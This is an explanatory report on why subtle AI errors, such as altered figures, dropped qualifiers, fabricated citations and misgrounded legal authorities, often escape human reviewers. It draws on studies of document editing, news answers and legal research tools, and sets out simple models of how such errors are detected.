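# Why small, plausible AI errors get past human reviewers

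## What counts as a subtle error, and how a reviewer could catch one

Language models now draft contract summaries, replies to patients, research notes and news copy, and a person usually reads the draft before anyone relies on it. Some of the mistakes that reviewers miss are *subtle errors*. These are wrong details that fit their context, so a reviewer can usually find them only by comparing the text with its source. A *fabrication* is an invented item, such as a court case, a study or a clause, that has no counterpart in the source or in the world. Both occur in ordinary work without any intent to deceive.

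Take a supply contract of 30 clauses. A purchasing manager asks an AI model for a summary, and the summary contains about 200 details that someone could check against the contract. Nearly all of them are right. Four are wrong:

| Detail | Contract | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on yearly price rises | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Start date | 1 April | 1 July |
| Termination | A party "may terminate if a material breach is not remedied within 30 days of notice" | A party "may terminate within 30 days of notice of a material breach" |
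| Clause 47 | No such clause | A reference to clause 47 |

A buyer who spends 1 million a year and believes the cap is 5.3% would accept a rise of 53,000, when the contract allows only 35,000. The buyer would lose 18,000 in the first year, and the gap compounds. The wrong start date puts the two sides three months apart. A supplier following the contract would deliver goods on 1 April, when the buyer has no space for them and perhaps no budget.

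The error in the termination clause is the hardest of the four to catch, because both versions use the same terms: terminate, material breach, notice, 30 days. Under the contract, notice starts a 30-day period for fixing the breach, and the right to terminate arises only if the breach outlasts that period. The summary's wording gives the right immediately and ends it after 30 days, which is nearly the reverse. A buyer who trusts the summary and terminates on day 10 has probably broken the contract. If the buyer instead waits until day 35 and the breach remains, they have just gained the right to terminate but think it has lapsed.

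Clause 47 is fabricated, since the contract ends at clause 30. An argument that relies on clause 47 will fail as soon as the other side checks the contract.

Lawyers have encountered both kinds of mistake. In *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, Ehrlich (2026) notes that invented court cases have led to sanctions against dozens of American lawyers, but suspects that "factual drift" may be more pervasive. A model generates each draft afresh instead of copying the last one, so a dollar amount, a date or even the plaintiff's identity can change between drafts.

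Researchers mostly call these errors "hallucinations", a term that has no agreed definition, according to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026). Most papers on the subject report a single error rate for all types of hallucination, which is little help in understanding what kinds of error a reviewer faces. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, sets out the standard division between "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the input, and "extrinsic" ones, which conflict with the training data or with reality.

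*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) fits the contract example more closely. It is a collection of nearly 18,000 AI responses that human annotators checked against the source passages and marked up. Its scheme separates *conflict* with the source (the price cap, the date, the termination clause) from *baseless* information (clause 47). The match is imperfect because baseless information also includes small unsupported additions, some of them true.

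The distinction matters at least for software. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) describes an automatic detector that found between 76% and 83% of the baseless material in that collection but only 16% to 18% of the conflicts. The paper conjectures that baseless material often contains information absent from the source, so the model's internal representation of it is distinct, whereas an altered detail reuses the source's own material. These figures don't carry over to human reviewers, who read differently from the detector.

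### Reading alone and source comparison

A reviewer can catch a wrong detail by *reading alone* if it contradicts something the reviewer knows or another part of the text. Otherwise the reviewer needs *source comparison*, checking the detail against the document or data it came from. Ehrlich makes nearly the same distinction between recognition-based and verification-based proofreading. Ehrlich argues that lawyers trained on their own drafts learned to ask whether a passage looks right, which worked because they had found the material themselves and knew where it came from. They don't have that knowledge with an AI draft, and reading it more slowly doesn't provide it.

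An attentive reader can catch some altered details without opening another document. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), researchers planted errors in scientific manuscripts. One error changed a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times near the start of a paper, while the results still had 2.25. Another added "p = 0.08" to a statement that a method "significantly outperforms" its rival, though by the usual convention a significant result needs p below 0.05.

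The contract summary gives a reviewer far fewer clues. A cap of 5.3% is unremarkable, some contracts do start on 1 July, and many include a 30-day termination right. If the summary had repeated the correct 3.5% in a later paragraph on pricing, the reader could have noticed the contradiction. A reader who knows the contract's length could notice that clause 47 conflicts with it. Other readers can do an existence check by glancing at the last page, since they only need to see whether the clause is there, not read it.

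Comparing a text with its source does not catch errors copied from the source. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, separate faithfulness to a source from factual truth, and a text can have one without the other. If the contract itself contained the wrong date, a summary that repeated it would pass the comparison.

For a single wrong detail, a simple formula keeps track of the ways to succeed and fail:

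**P(caught) = [r + (1 − r) × s × d] × c**

Here *r* is the chance that the reviewer notices the error by reading alone. If the reviewer misses it (probability 1 − *r*), they can still select the detail for comparison (chance *s*), and the comparison can then show the difference (chance *d*). However the error is found, someone still has to correct the text (chance *c*).

Suppose s = 0.3, d = 0.8 and c = 0.95. For a wrong detail that fits its context well, r might be 0.05, so the chance of catching the error is (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.8) × 0.95, or about 26%. For one that clashes with its surroundings, r might be 0.5, and the same formula gives about 59%. These inputs are illustrative and have not been measured. The formula is meant to show where a reviewer can miss an error, not to predict any real reviewer's results.

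An s of 0.3 means comparing 60 of the summary's 200 details with the contract, which is already a fair amount of work. If r is 0.05 for each of the three altered details and the catches are independent, the reviewer has about a 2% chance of finding and fixing all three. Comparing every detail (s = 1) would raise the chance for each one from 26% to 77%, but not to 100%, because d and c are still below 1.

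Real cases show how each of the last three factors can fall short. For s, Ehrlich describes a near miss with a brief that cited the same case three times. Ehrlich had verified the first two mentions, but the third included a pithy quotation that the model had made up. The quotation captured the holding accurately and the case already felt checked, so Ehrlich moved on. Ehrlich caught the error only after later deciding to look up the quotation.

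Perhaps more surprisingly, d is below 1, which means a reviewer can put the text beside its source and still miss the difference. The *RAGTruth* annotators had degrees in English, communications or related fields, and saw the source passages and the AI responses on one page. Two annotators labelled each response independently. Their agreement was 91.8% on whole responses but only 78.8% on the exact words at fault.

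*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports a later relabelling that marked errors in 676 cases where the original annotators had marked none. In one, the source reported 100 people ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Both numbers appear in the source. The 676 cases don't measure d, though, because the largest group of new labels was for unsupported generalisations, and careful people can disagree about what counts as one. As with the passenger count, a reviewer could miss the error in the termination clause by checking only that its details appear in the source. A reviewer who looks for "30 days", "notice" and "material breach" in the contract will find all three, and may tick the item without noticing that the condition about remedy has been left out.

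An attempt to deal with an AI error can introduce another, as happened in an English insolvency case that Goodman describes in a 2026 *Law Gazette* article. The law firm Pinsent Masons had put inaccurate AI-generated material before the court. When the judge queried a citation, the junior associate responsible replied with a further AI-generated explanation, which was also inaccurate.

### Detection rate, false alarm and response criterion

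The formula describes a single error, while studies of reviewers usually report the *detection rate*, the share of the errors present that reviewers find. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised in the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, 4 of which contained errors. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, a detection rate of about one third. Only one of the 20 corrected all four. The researchers counted an error as caught only if the physician's edits removed it before sending, so a physician who felt uneasy about a faulty draft but sent it unchanged counted as missing the error. Their rate therefore covers the whole formula, including c.

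A detection rate should be read alongside the number of *false alarms*, which are correct details marked as wrong. A reviewer who marks all 200 details in the contract summary as wrong will catch every error and be useless. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI checkers for clinical notes, calls a detection figure without a false-alarm rate "uninterpretable". One checking recipe in that study flagged 98.7% of the error-free notes.

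The *response criterion* is how much evidence a reviewer needs before calling something an error, and it affects both counts. It is separate from the ability to tell errors from correct text. A nervous reviewer and a relaxed one may see the same things in a text and still raise very different numbers of queries.

The same study tested an AI model as the reviewer. The researchers gave it 156 clinical texts with an error and 144 without, under two instructions that were identical except that one also asked for completeness. The extra request raised the share of faulty texts the model flagged from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it also raised the share of clean texts wrongly flagged from 52.8% to 72.9%. It mainly lowered the model's threshold for flagging a text. The model's ability to separate faulty texts from clean ones was almost the same under both instructions, at 0.800 and 0.811 on a scale where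 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Where should the criterion sit? Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, take the answer from signal detection theory, the branch of statistics that deals with picking out signals from noise. The reviewer should call a detail wrong when the evidence is more probable, by at least a certain factor, if the detail is wrong than if it is right. That factor is

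**(share of details that are right ÷ share that are wrong) × (stake in leaving a right detail alone ÷ stake in catching a wrong one)**

where each stake adds the benefit of the right call to the cost of the wrong one. In the contract summary 196 details are right and 4 are wrong, so the first ratio is 49. If the two stakes were equal, the reviewer should speak up only on evidence 49 times as probable under an error as under a correct detail. But they are far from equal. A false alarm costs a minute with the contract and a miss could cost 18,000, so a sensible reviewer will query a good many details that turn out to be fine. Peh and colleagues, who design tests of how well people work with AI, add a warning for anyone measuring this skill: a test that scores only the errors caught rewards suspicion. They recommend putting true but surprising statements beside the planted errors.

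### Subtle for whom, and how serious

Whether an error is subtle depends on who is reading. The manager who negotiated the price cap will probably notice that 5.3% is wrong, while a colleague who joined last week has no reason to question it. In the formula, r for that figure is high for the manager and low for the colleague. Even trained people doing the same task differ widely. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study in which twelve radiologists looked for missing words that a reader could detect from the report's own text. Individual detection rates ranged from 42% to 92%.

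Whether an error is subtle also depends on what the reader has to hand. Niu and colleagues class incorrect numbers as "evident" conflicts. In one of their examples, a response gave 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy as the best time for ultrasound pictures, when the source gave 24 to 30. The "evident" label is reasonable when the source is on the same page. A patient with only the response would see a plausible range of weeks, so the error is subtle by the definition used for the contract. The two labels don't conflict, because "evident" assumes a reader who already has the source open.

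None of this has much to do with how serious an error is. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, needed a way to score the damage that models do when they edit documents, and a general measure of how similar two texts look would not do. Their example is a recipe. Turning 200 g of butter into 800 g changes one character and ruins the dish, while turning 200 g into 0.2 kg changes more characters and has no effect at all. (Anyone who bakes would catch the 800 g by reading alone.)

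A subtle error in a contract can also cause harm long after signing. Goodman quotes David Howorth of Avvoka, a contract-automation company, who calls invented citations "findable eventually" and thinks a plausible clause that is wrong for the job is the harder problem. Alex Smith of iManage, a document-management company, adds that in litigation the opponent has every reason to look for mistakes, whereas a signed agreement may go unexamined until something goes wrong. Both work for firms that sell software to lawyers, and neither offers figures. The termination clause supports their point, though, because neither side has a reason to reread it until one of them wants to leave.

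## How language models change details while leaving the text intact

When a language model shortens or corrects a contract, it usually writes out the whole new version instead of editing the original in place, as a person would in a word processor. Any word can therefore come out differently, including those nobody asked it to change.

### Writing the text out again

A model works in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or short runs of characters. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary on how well that token would come next, given the contract, the user's instruction and the text so far. The software picks a token, usually one of the highest-scoring, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The contract only affects the scores, so even a correct "3.5%" is generated rather than copied from the contract. With a capable model, the effect is so strong that the software nearly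 always picks the right token.

Language models are prone to errors in numbers. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software that divides text into tokens can break a number into several pieces, so the model may have to make four separate choices to write "3.5%". The surrounding text also helps the model less with digits than with words. Few words other than "terminate" would make sense in a termination clause, whereas 5.3% reads just as well as 3.5%.

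*When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the right token scored above or below the strongest alternative at each point as a model copied a passage. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, most correctly copied tokens scored well above the alternatives. Substitutions typically occurred where the right token scored just below another. In one long random key, the model wrote "Ipv" for "IPv" and got everything around it right.

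These margins translate into probabilities. If only two tokens are in contention and the right one leads by *m*, then under ordinary random sampling

**P(wrong token) = 1 / (1 + e^m)**

If the right token's score leads by 5, the model picks the wrong token 0.7% of the time. With a lead of 1, that rises to 27%, and if the right token trails by 0.2, it reaches 55%. Many systems let the user reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. This makes errors less likely when the right token leads narrowly, but more likely when it trails.

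The price cap could have gone wrong if caps of 5% were common in the model's training data, so that "5" scored slightly above "3". Once the model has written "5", that digit is part of the text it continues from, and ".3%" is a reasonable continuation.

Small error rates add up over a document. If a model gets each detail right with probability *q*, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all *N* details right is q^N. At 98% per detail, a summary with 200 details would contain four errors on average, like the contract summary, and fewer than 2% of such summaries would have no errors. At 99.9%, nearly one summary in five would still have at least one wrong detail.

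Haque and colleagues made the same kind of calculation and found that real models did worse than it predicted, because accuracy per item fell as the lists grew. They asked 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, to copy long decimal numbers into a program. About 41% of the runs with 100 numbers were perfect, but none of the 2,200 runs with 300 numbers was. However, 45% of the 300-number runs contained none of the expected numbers, which a reviewer would be unlikely to miss, so the drop to zero is poor evidence about isolated wrong digits.

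Stronger models seem to be good at plain copying. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports that frontier models copy random strings accurately and fail mainly on repetitive ones. Asked to copy 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote too many, stopped early or returned nothing.

In a test on contracts by Zhang and colleagues, the best of three larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reproduced the requested clauses exactly only 56% of the time, but that score counts any difference as a failure, including a missing heading or faulty formatting. Extra training on the task raised Qwen3-8B's score from 16% to 96%, which suggests that most of its earlier failures were errors in where a clause started and stopped, or in its layout, rather than garbled words.

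Stopping too early can still change a text's meaning. When asked for a full laboratory procedure, one model gave only the first sentence and omitted the next, which described the control cells. In a contract, the omitted sentence may well contain an exception to the one before it.

### What paraphrase does to qualifiers

Most people who give a model a contract don't want an exact copy. They want it shorter or clearer, so the model has to change the wording, and some of the words that look easiest to drop carry legal weight. These invented examples show how little needs to change:

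| Contract | Paraphrase | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier **shall** replace faulty goods | The supplier may replace faulty goods | A duty becomes a choice |
| The supplier **may** raise prices in April | The supplier will raise prices in April | A possibility becomes a certainty |
| The contract renews each year **unless** a party objects | The contract renews each year | The way out disappears |
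| The buyer must report defects **within** 30 days of delivery | The buyer must report defects 30 days after delivery | A deadline becomes a fixed date |

Every paraphrase is grammatical and on topic. The lost "unless" is perhaps the hardest error for a reviewer to catch, because the missing words don't look like a gap in a summary, which is supposed to leave things out. Haque and colleagues suggest that training contributes to the problem because developers reward models for being helpful and concise, which may push them to restructure a text when the user needs it word for word.

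Language models can change what a text says even when asked to correct only its grammar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, using comments that human experts had given the students. One student had written that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready". When told to correct only the grammar, a Claude Haiku model reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and dropped "perhaps" from the claim that America is not ready.

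The new sentence reverses the comparison and omits "perhaps". An attentive reader could catch the reversal without the original, because the reason given now counts against the conclusion. The reader would need the original to notice that "perhaps" is missing.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared all the essays by converting each into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The models' revisions moved further from the originals than the students' own revisions did, and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits. Because this method measures overall drift, it can't show how often the models dropped qualifiers. The models also had the experts' comments, some of which were about content, so part of the drift may have come from acting on them.

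Similarly, *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) describes models that fix a bug but also rewrite code that had nothing wrong with it. Telling the models to preserve the rest of the code reduced the unnecessary rewriting in all 50 settings compared and slightly improved the fixes in 40. Some of the rewriting is evidently default behavior that users can reduce with an instruction.

Asking for accuracy has worked less well in summaries of research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original texts. Most of the models produced summaries with broader conclusions than the research supported, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. If a study found that a drug reduced pain in 60 adults with one condition, for example, such a summary might say that the drug reduces pain. DeepSeek,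 ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases.

Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, although the newest in the study date from early 2025. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest lowering the temperature. That would help if a model gives the careful wording only a slightly higher probability than the broad claim, but not if it gives the broad claim the higher probability.

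### Numbers and quotations in news answers

The largest set of checked examples from everyday use comes from journalism. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to news questions. The free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave these answers in May and June 2025. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had a significant problem with accuracy.

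That 20% includes invented facts and quotations as well as altered ones, so the rate of subtle errors must be lower. But some are hard to see. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical segment from Radio France, but changed the speaker's remark from the past tense to the present and added "non, non" at the end. The altered quote sounds like natural speech, and only someone with the transcript could tell that the speaker hadn't said it.

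The error rate varied widely with the type of question. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. A death toll changes daily, and a week-old figure looks the same as a current one.

The assistants had been improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in the first round, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second. In October 2025 the EBU (2025) was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but no later round appears to have come out. The latest rates describe free assistants from mid-2025, and today's assistants are probably better.

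### Twenty edits in a row

Unlike a news answer, a working document may pass through the model many times. Laban and colleagues built DELEGATE-52 to test how much of a document survives repeated editing. It covers 310 work environments across 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, 5 to 10 editing tasks, and related files that the tasks don't require.

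The researchers pair each task with one that reverses it. For example, a model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a new session with no record of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the researchers can measure the damage without anyone writing a correct answer. Ten round trips make up 20 interactions.

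After each round trip, a program breaks the returned document into its parts and compares them with the original. For a recipe, ingredients and steps each make up 40% of the score and tips the other 20%. The result is a *reconstruction score*, where 100% means that nothing of substance has changed. These are the average scores for 5 of the 19 models:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions |
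|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9% | 49.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 14.7% |

The first three, the study's frontier models, lost about 25% of the content on average, while the average loss across all 19 models was 50%. The middle column better reflects a single edit. It shows that the best models lost between 3% and 6% over an edit and its reversal.

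Results varied greatly by domain. Of the 19 models, 17 left Python code almost intact, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98%, the researchers' threshold for being ready for such work, in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models damaged ordinary prose more than repetitive, structured files. They also did worse on longer documents. GPT 5.4 ended at 91% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 60% on documents of 10,000. It also did worse when the tasks varied, keeping 67% of the content when they rotated, compared with about 87% when it repeated one edit and its inverse ten times.

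Four GPT models did worse when the researchers gave them basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. Scores fell by 6 points on average and by 3 for GPT 5.4. A program can move a ledger entry without retyping it, but Laban told VentureBeat that when models can't do an edit with a program, they read and rewrite entire files. Even GPT 5.4 wrote files out token by token in about half of its edits. Laban expects tools built for a particular kind of file to do better.

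Most of the damage came in a few large losses. The researchers counted a round trip as a critical failure if it lowered the score by at least 10 points, and such failures made up 81% of GPT 5.4's losses and 86% of those of the other two frontier models. A large drop in the score isn't necessarily easy for a reader to notice, however. A model that converts every amount in a ledger at the wrong exchange rate could lose as many points in one step as a model that drops half the entries, but its ledger would still look neat. The researchers inspected low-scoring documents by hand and found real damage, but they didn't test whether readers would notice it, so the study can't give a detection rate for either kind of error.

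The test also can't show whether an edit or its reversal went wrong, because one score covers both, and it doesn't cover edits that nobody could reverse. In about one step in six, the models carried out only part of the instruction. Partial edits are easier to undo, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

Microsoft published *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* after the paper had attracted attention. The note describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps. According to Microsoft, current production systems can reduce the damage through verification, coordination between components and specialised tools. That is plausible, but the note gives no measurements of the reduction.

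Newer models would probably score higher. The GPT family's score rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, and Laban told VentureBeat that models would soon reach the top of the scale if the trend continued. No one seems to have published a rerun with models released since the paper appeared in April 2026.

### From deletion to corruption

As models improved, the kind of damage changed too. Laban and colleagues separated content that had disappeared from content that was still there but wrong, using a count of each document's parts:

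**coverage = parts returned ÷ parts in the original (at most 1)**

**deletion = 1 − coverage**

**corruption = coverage − reconstruction score**

If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 95 and scores 0.80, deletion accounts for 0.05 of the 0.20 loss and corruption for the other 0.15. In the 38 domains where such a count made sense, deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for two weak models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

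Applying those shares to the final scores gives a rough idea of the amounts. GPT 4o lost about 85 points, some 61 to deletion and 24 to corruption. Claude 4.6 Opus lost about 27, of which deletion took 6 or 7 and corruption about 20. On this estimate the better model had got rid of nearly nine tenths of the deletion and only a small part of the corruption. (It also kept far more content that could have gone wrong, so a given entry in its documents was much more likely to be right.)

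A reviewer can often spot deletion without reading closely. If a contract of 30 clauses comes back from an edit with 26, the numbering or the page count will probably show it. Corruption leaves all 30 clauses in place, so the reviewer has to compare their contents with the original to find the errors. Laban and colleagues also suggest that deletion may be easier to notice than corruption. The document from GPT 4o would be so obviously ruined that nobody would use it. The one from Claude 4.6 Opus would be nearly full length but contain a comparable amount of wrong content.

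However, "corruption" includes more than subtle errors. When the researchers sorted individual failures by type, they counted duplicated passages, reordered content and broken syntax as corruption, and a reader might notice some of those at a glance. The models also differed less in that analysis, with deletion making up 43% of the failures for GPT 4o and 28% for Claude 4.6 Opus. The formula can also miss deletions because it relies on the number of parts. If a model drops one ledger entry and invents another, the total stays at 100, and a reviewer who only counts the entries will miss the deletion too.

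## Whether fabrications really are caught more often

The evidence that reviewers catch fabrications more often than small alterations is limited, and much of it comes from lists of errors that somebody eventually found. One would expect a reviewer to catch the invented clause 47 more readily than the altered price cap, because no such clause exists, whereas 5.3% belongs to a real clause that the summary otherwise describes correctly.

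### Reading without a source

In the most direct experiment, from January 2024, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (*Fakes of Varying Shades*, 2024) asked 419 people in the United States to judge answers to general-knowledge questions. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, wrote three versions of each answer. One was genuine, and the researchers checked it by hand. For the other two, they prompted the model to play a game that it won by adding either subtle falsehoods ("minor") or substantial, noticeable ones ("major").

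Each participant saw 18 answers to different questions, six of each kind, in random order. They rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), with 3 for unsure. About half also saw a warning that the answer might contain inaccurate information, which appeared with every answer. The researchers counted a falsehood as recognised if the participant rated it 1 or 2.

| Answer | Rated inaccurate | Unsure | Rated accurate | Rated inaccurate, with warning |
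|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major falsehood | 48.4% | 24.3% | 27.3% | 57.4% |
| Minor falsehood | 25.3% | 24.6% | 50.1% | 31.8% |
| Genuine | 8.6% | 18.9% | 72.5% | 8.0% |

Without a warning, participants recognised major falsehoods nearly twice as often as minor ones, and they accepted half of the minor ones as accurate.

Participants could tell minor falsehoods from genuine answers to some extent, since they called the falsehoods inaccurate about three times as often. They still scored below 40% on minor falsehoods, which Nahar and colleagues use as the chance level because someone picking at random from the five-point scale would choose 1 or 2 that often. The rate at which participants called genuine answers inaccurate is a better baseline, because they leaned towards believing what they read. A person who leans that way can score below 40% even with some ability to spot falsehoods.

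The warning raised the detection rate for both kinds of falsehood and left false alarms almost unchanged, so it seems to have helped people tell true from false rather than just making them more willing to call something false. People who saw the warning still missed more than two thirds of the minor falsehoods.

These figures are hard to apply to a reviewer at work. The model is long out of date, and the participants had no source document to compare the answers with. The researchers chose not to ask whether participants knew the right answers, since asking would have made them pay more attention to accuracy. The results therefore can't distinguish ignorance from semantic illusions, in which a reader misses a wrong word despite knowing the right one.

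A bigger problem is what counted as minor and major. In one answer, "white" became a "pale violet hue" in the minor version and "a brilliant shade of neon green" in the major one, which also mentioned a closely guarded secret of space agencies. Another answer gave Napoleon's height as 1.69 metres, which became 1.63 in the minor version and 2.18 in the major one. The change to 1.63 is much like an altered figure in a contract, but the model also added that Napoleon was notably shorter than other men of his time. That matches a popular myth, which probably made the wrong number easier to believe.

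The major falsehoods in this experiment were strange claims, not invented sources. An invented court case usually looks ordinary, with two names, a court and a year. So the experiment is good evidence that readers notice implausible statements more often than plausible ones, but a well-formed fabrication may be as plausible as a wrong percentage.

People's accounts are consistent with this. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) found that 58% of the users who had come across hallucinations named poor content quality as the main sign, which an invented case in perfect legal format doesn't show.

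*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) comes closer to ordinary review, because it had experts read AI answers to scholarly questions. Without being told what to look for, the experts rarely caught even made-up citation details, and then only by chance, as when one noticed a mistake in their own name. When they worked from a list of error types, several kinds of hallucination were among the errors they identified most often, which suggests that they could find fabrications, but mostly when they were looking for them.

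### Existence checks and source comparison

A reviewer who does look can start by checking that the cited sources exist. Searching a legal database for a case name shows within seconds whether the case is there, and software can do the same for every citation in a document. But a real case with an altered quotation will pass this check, as will a real clause with the wrong percentage. To catch those errors, the reviewer has to compare the document with the source.

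UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court began requiring verification that legal authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited".

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured how well software copes with each kind of error. Most of their test material came from briefs filed in American appeal courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors of five types in half of these excerpts, and added 300 AI-written statements of what a case had decided. AI agents then looked for the errors, using web search and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. The table gives the detection rates for two of the agents:

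| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Citation that doesn't exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name and citation that belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Quotation with a word or two changed | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Real case cited for something it doesn't support | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% | 3.6% |

Both agents did best on the first two rows, where looking up the citation is enough to expose the error. But the test probably exaggerates the gap between these rows and the others. The researchers based the non-existent citations on series of law reports that don't exist, which made them easy to catch. Many opinions in the free database also have no page numbers, so the agents often couldn't confirm that a cited page was wrong.

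GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations, even though the changes were tiny and kept the meaning, such as "falls within those carve-outs" becoming "resides within those exclusions". More than a third of its actions were searches inside opinions it had already retrieved. A subtle error isn't necessarily hard to find once a reviewer has the right passage open. However, Cossio notes that many automatic measures of hallucination, especially those that compare surface wording, can't detect a slightly altered number or date.

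GPT-5's thoroughness came with many false alarms. Only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.8. Even a simple existence check can mislead, because no database is complete. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener couldn't find. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them as errors, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two thirds.

A fabrication can also pass an existence check. A model may attach an invented case name to the citation of a real but unrelated case. UNC Law Library says that both main American legal databases have occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same citation. A lawyer who saw the link but didn't open it would conclude that the invented case exists.

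In 2025, according to MBHB's *AI Hallucination in Legal Cases Remain a Problem*, an expert declaration for Anthropic in a copyright case cited an article that appeared not to exist. The article was real, but Claude had garbled the reference while formatting it. Checking whether a source exists can therefore expose some altered details too, if they are details people use to look the source up.

Liu and colleagues found some accidental evidence about lawyers checking by hand. More than ten of GPT-5's apparent false alarms turned out to be real slips by the lawyers who wrote the original briefs. One was "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, and another was a citation to volume 216 instead of 276. These small errors had survived whatever review the briefs received before filing. The researchers didn't count how many slips the lawyers had caught, so this evidence doesn't give a detection rate.

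Lawyers can sometimes spot an invented case because they have never heard of it, but unfamiliarity is becoming a weaker clue. Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of ChatGPT to draft legal documents. The cases that GPT-3.5 cited were mostly landmarks, with a median of over 500 citations by later courts. For GPT-4o, the median was as low as 105. When a lawyer doesn't recognize many of the genuine cases in a draft, not recognizing a case is only weak evidence that it is invented.

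### Real cases, wrongly described

Legal research companies have tried to prevent invented cases by having their tools retrieve real documents before answering. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, asking legal research tools just over 200 questions in spring 2024. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave false or misleading information in more than a sixth of their answers, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so in a third.

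The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or *misgrounded*, meaning that it cited a source that doesn't support the claim. So an answer can cite a real case and still count as a hallucination. For example, Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the view that a lender who receives the collateral has got back part of the loan money, but the court had held the opposite. Lexis+ AI described one decision as good law, but the case it cited as support had overturned that decision.

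Both citations would pass a check that the case exists, and both cases are on the right subject. Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. To catch one, a lawyer has to read the case, judge its authority and compare it with the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) makes a similar argument, calling invented cases "the simplest failure, not the whole problem". A dissenting opinion, for instance, can be real and accurately quoted but still not support a statement about what the law is.

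This reasoning is persuasive, but Magesh and colleagues measured how often the tools made errors, not how often lawyers noticed them. Their scoring does suggest that comparing answers with their sources is difficult. A second expert, working from written rules, rescored 48 of the answers and agreed with the original label on 85.4% of them.

Lawyers still describe the same problem, although the tools have changed since 2024. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders, one interviewee complained that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that don't support the principle in question. Other interviewees found misleading summaries harder to detect than obvious citation errors. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions an October 2026 case in which the person who wrote several court filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming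 them.

### What the court cases contain

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated errors. *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 decisions by 17 May 2026. By October the total was 2,203, including 1,264 from 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?*. Pfefferkorn explains that Charlotin classifies the errors as fabricated authorities, false quotations from real ones, misrepresentations of real ones, or citations of outdated law.

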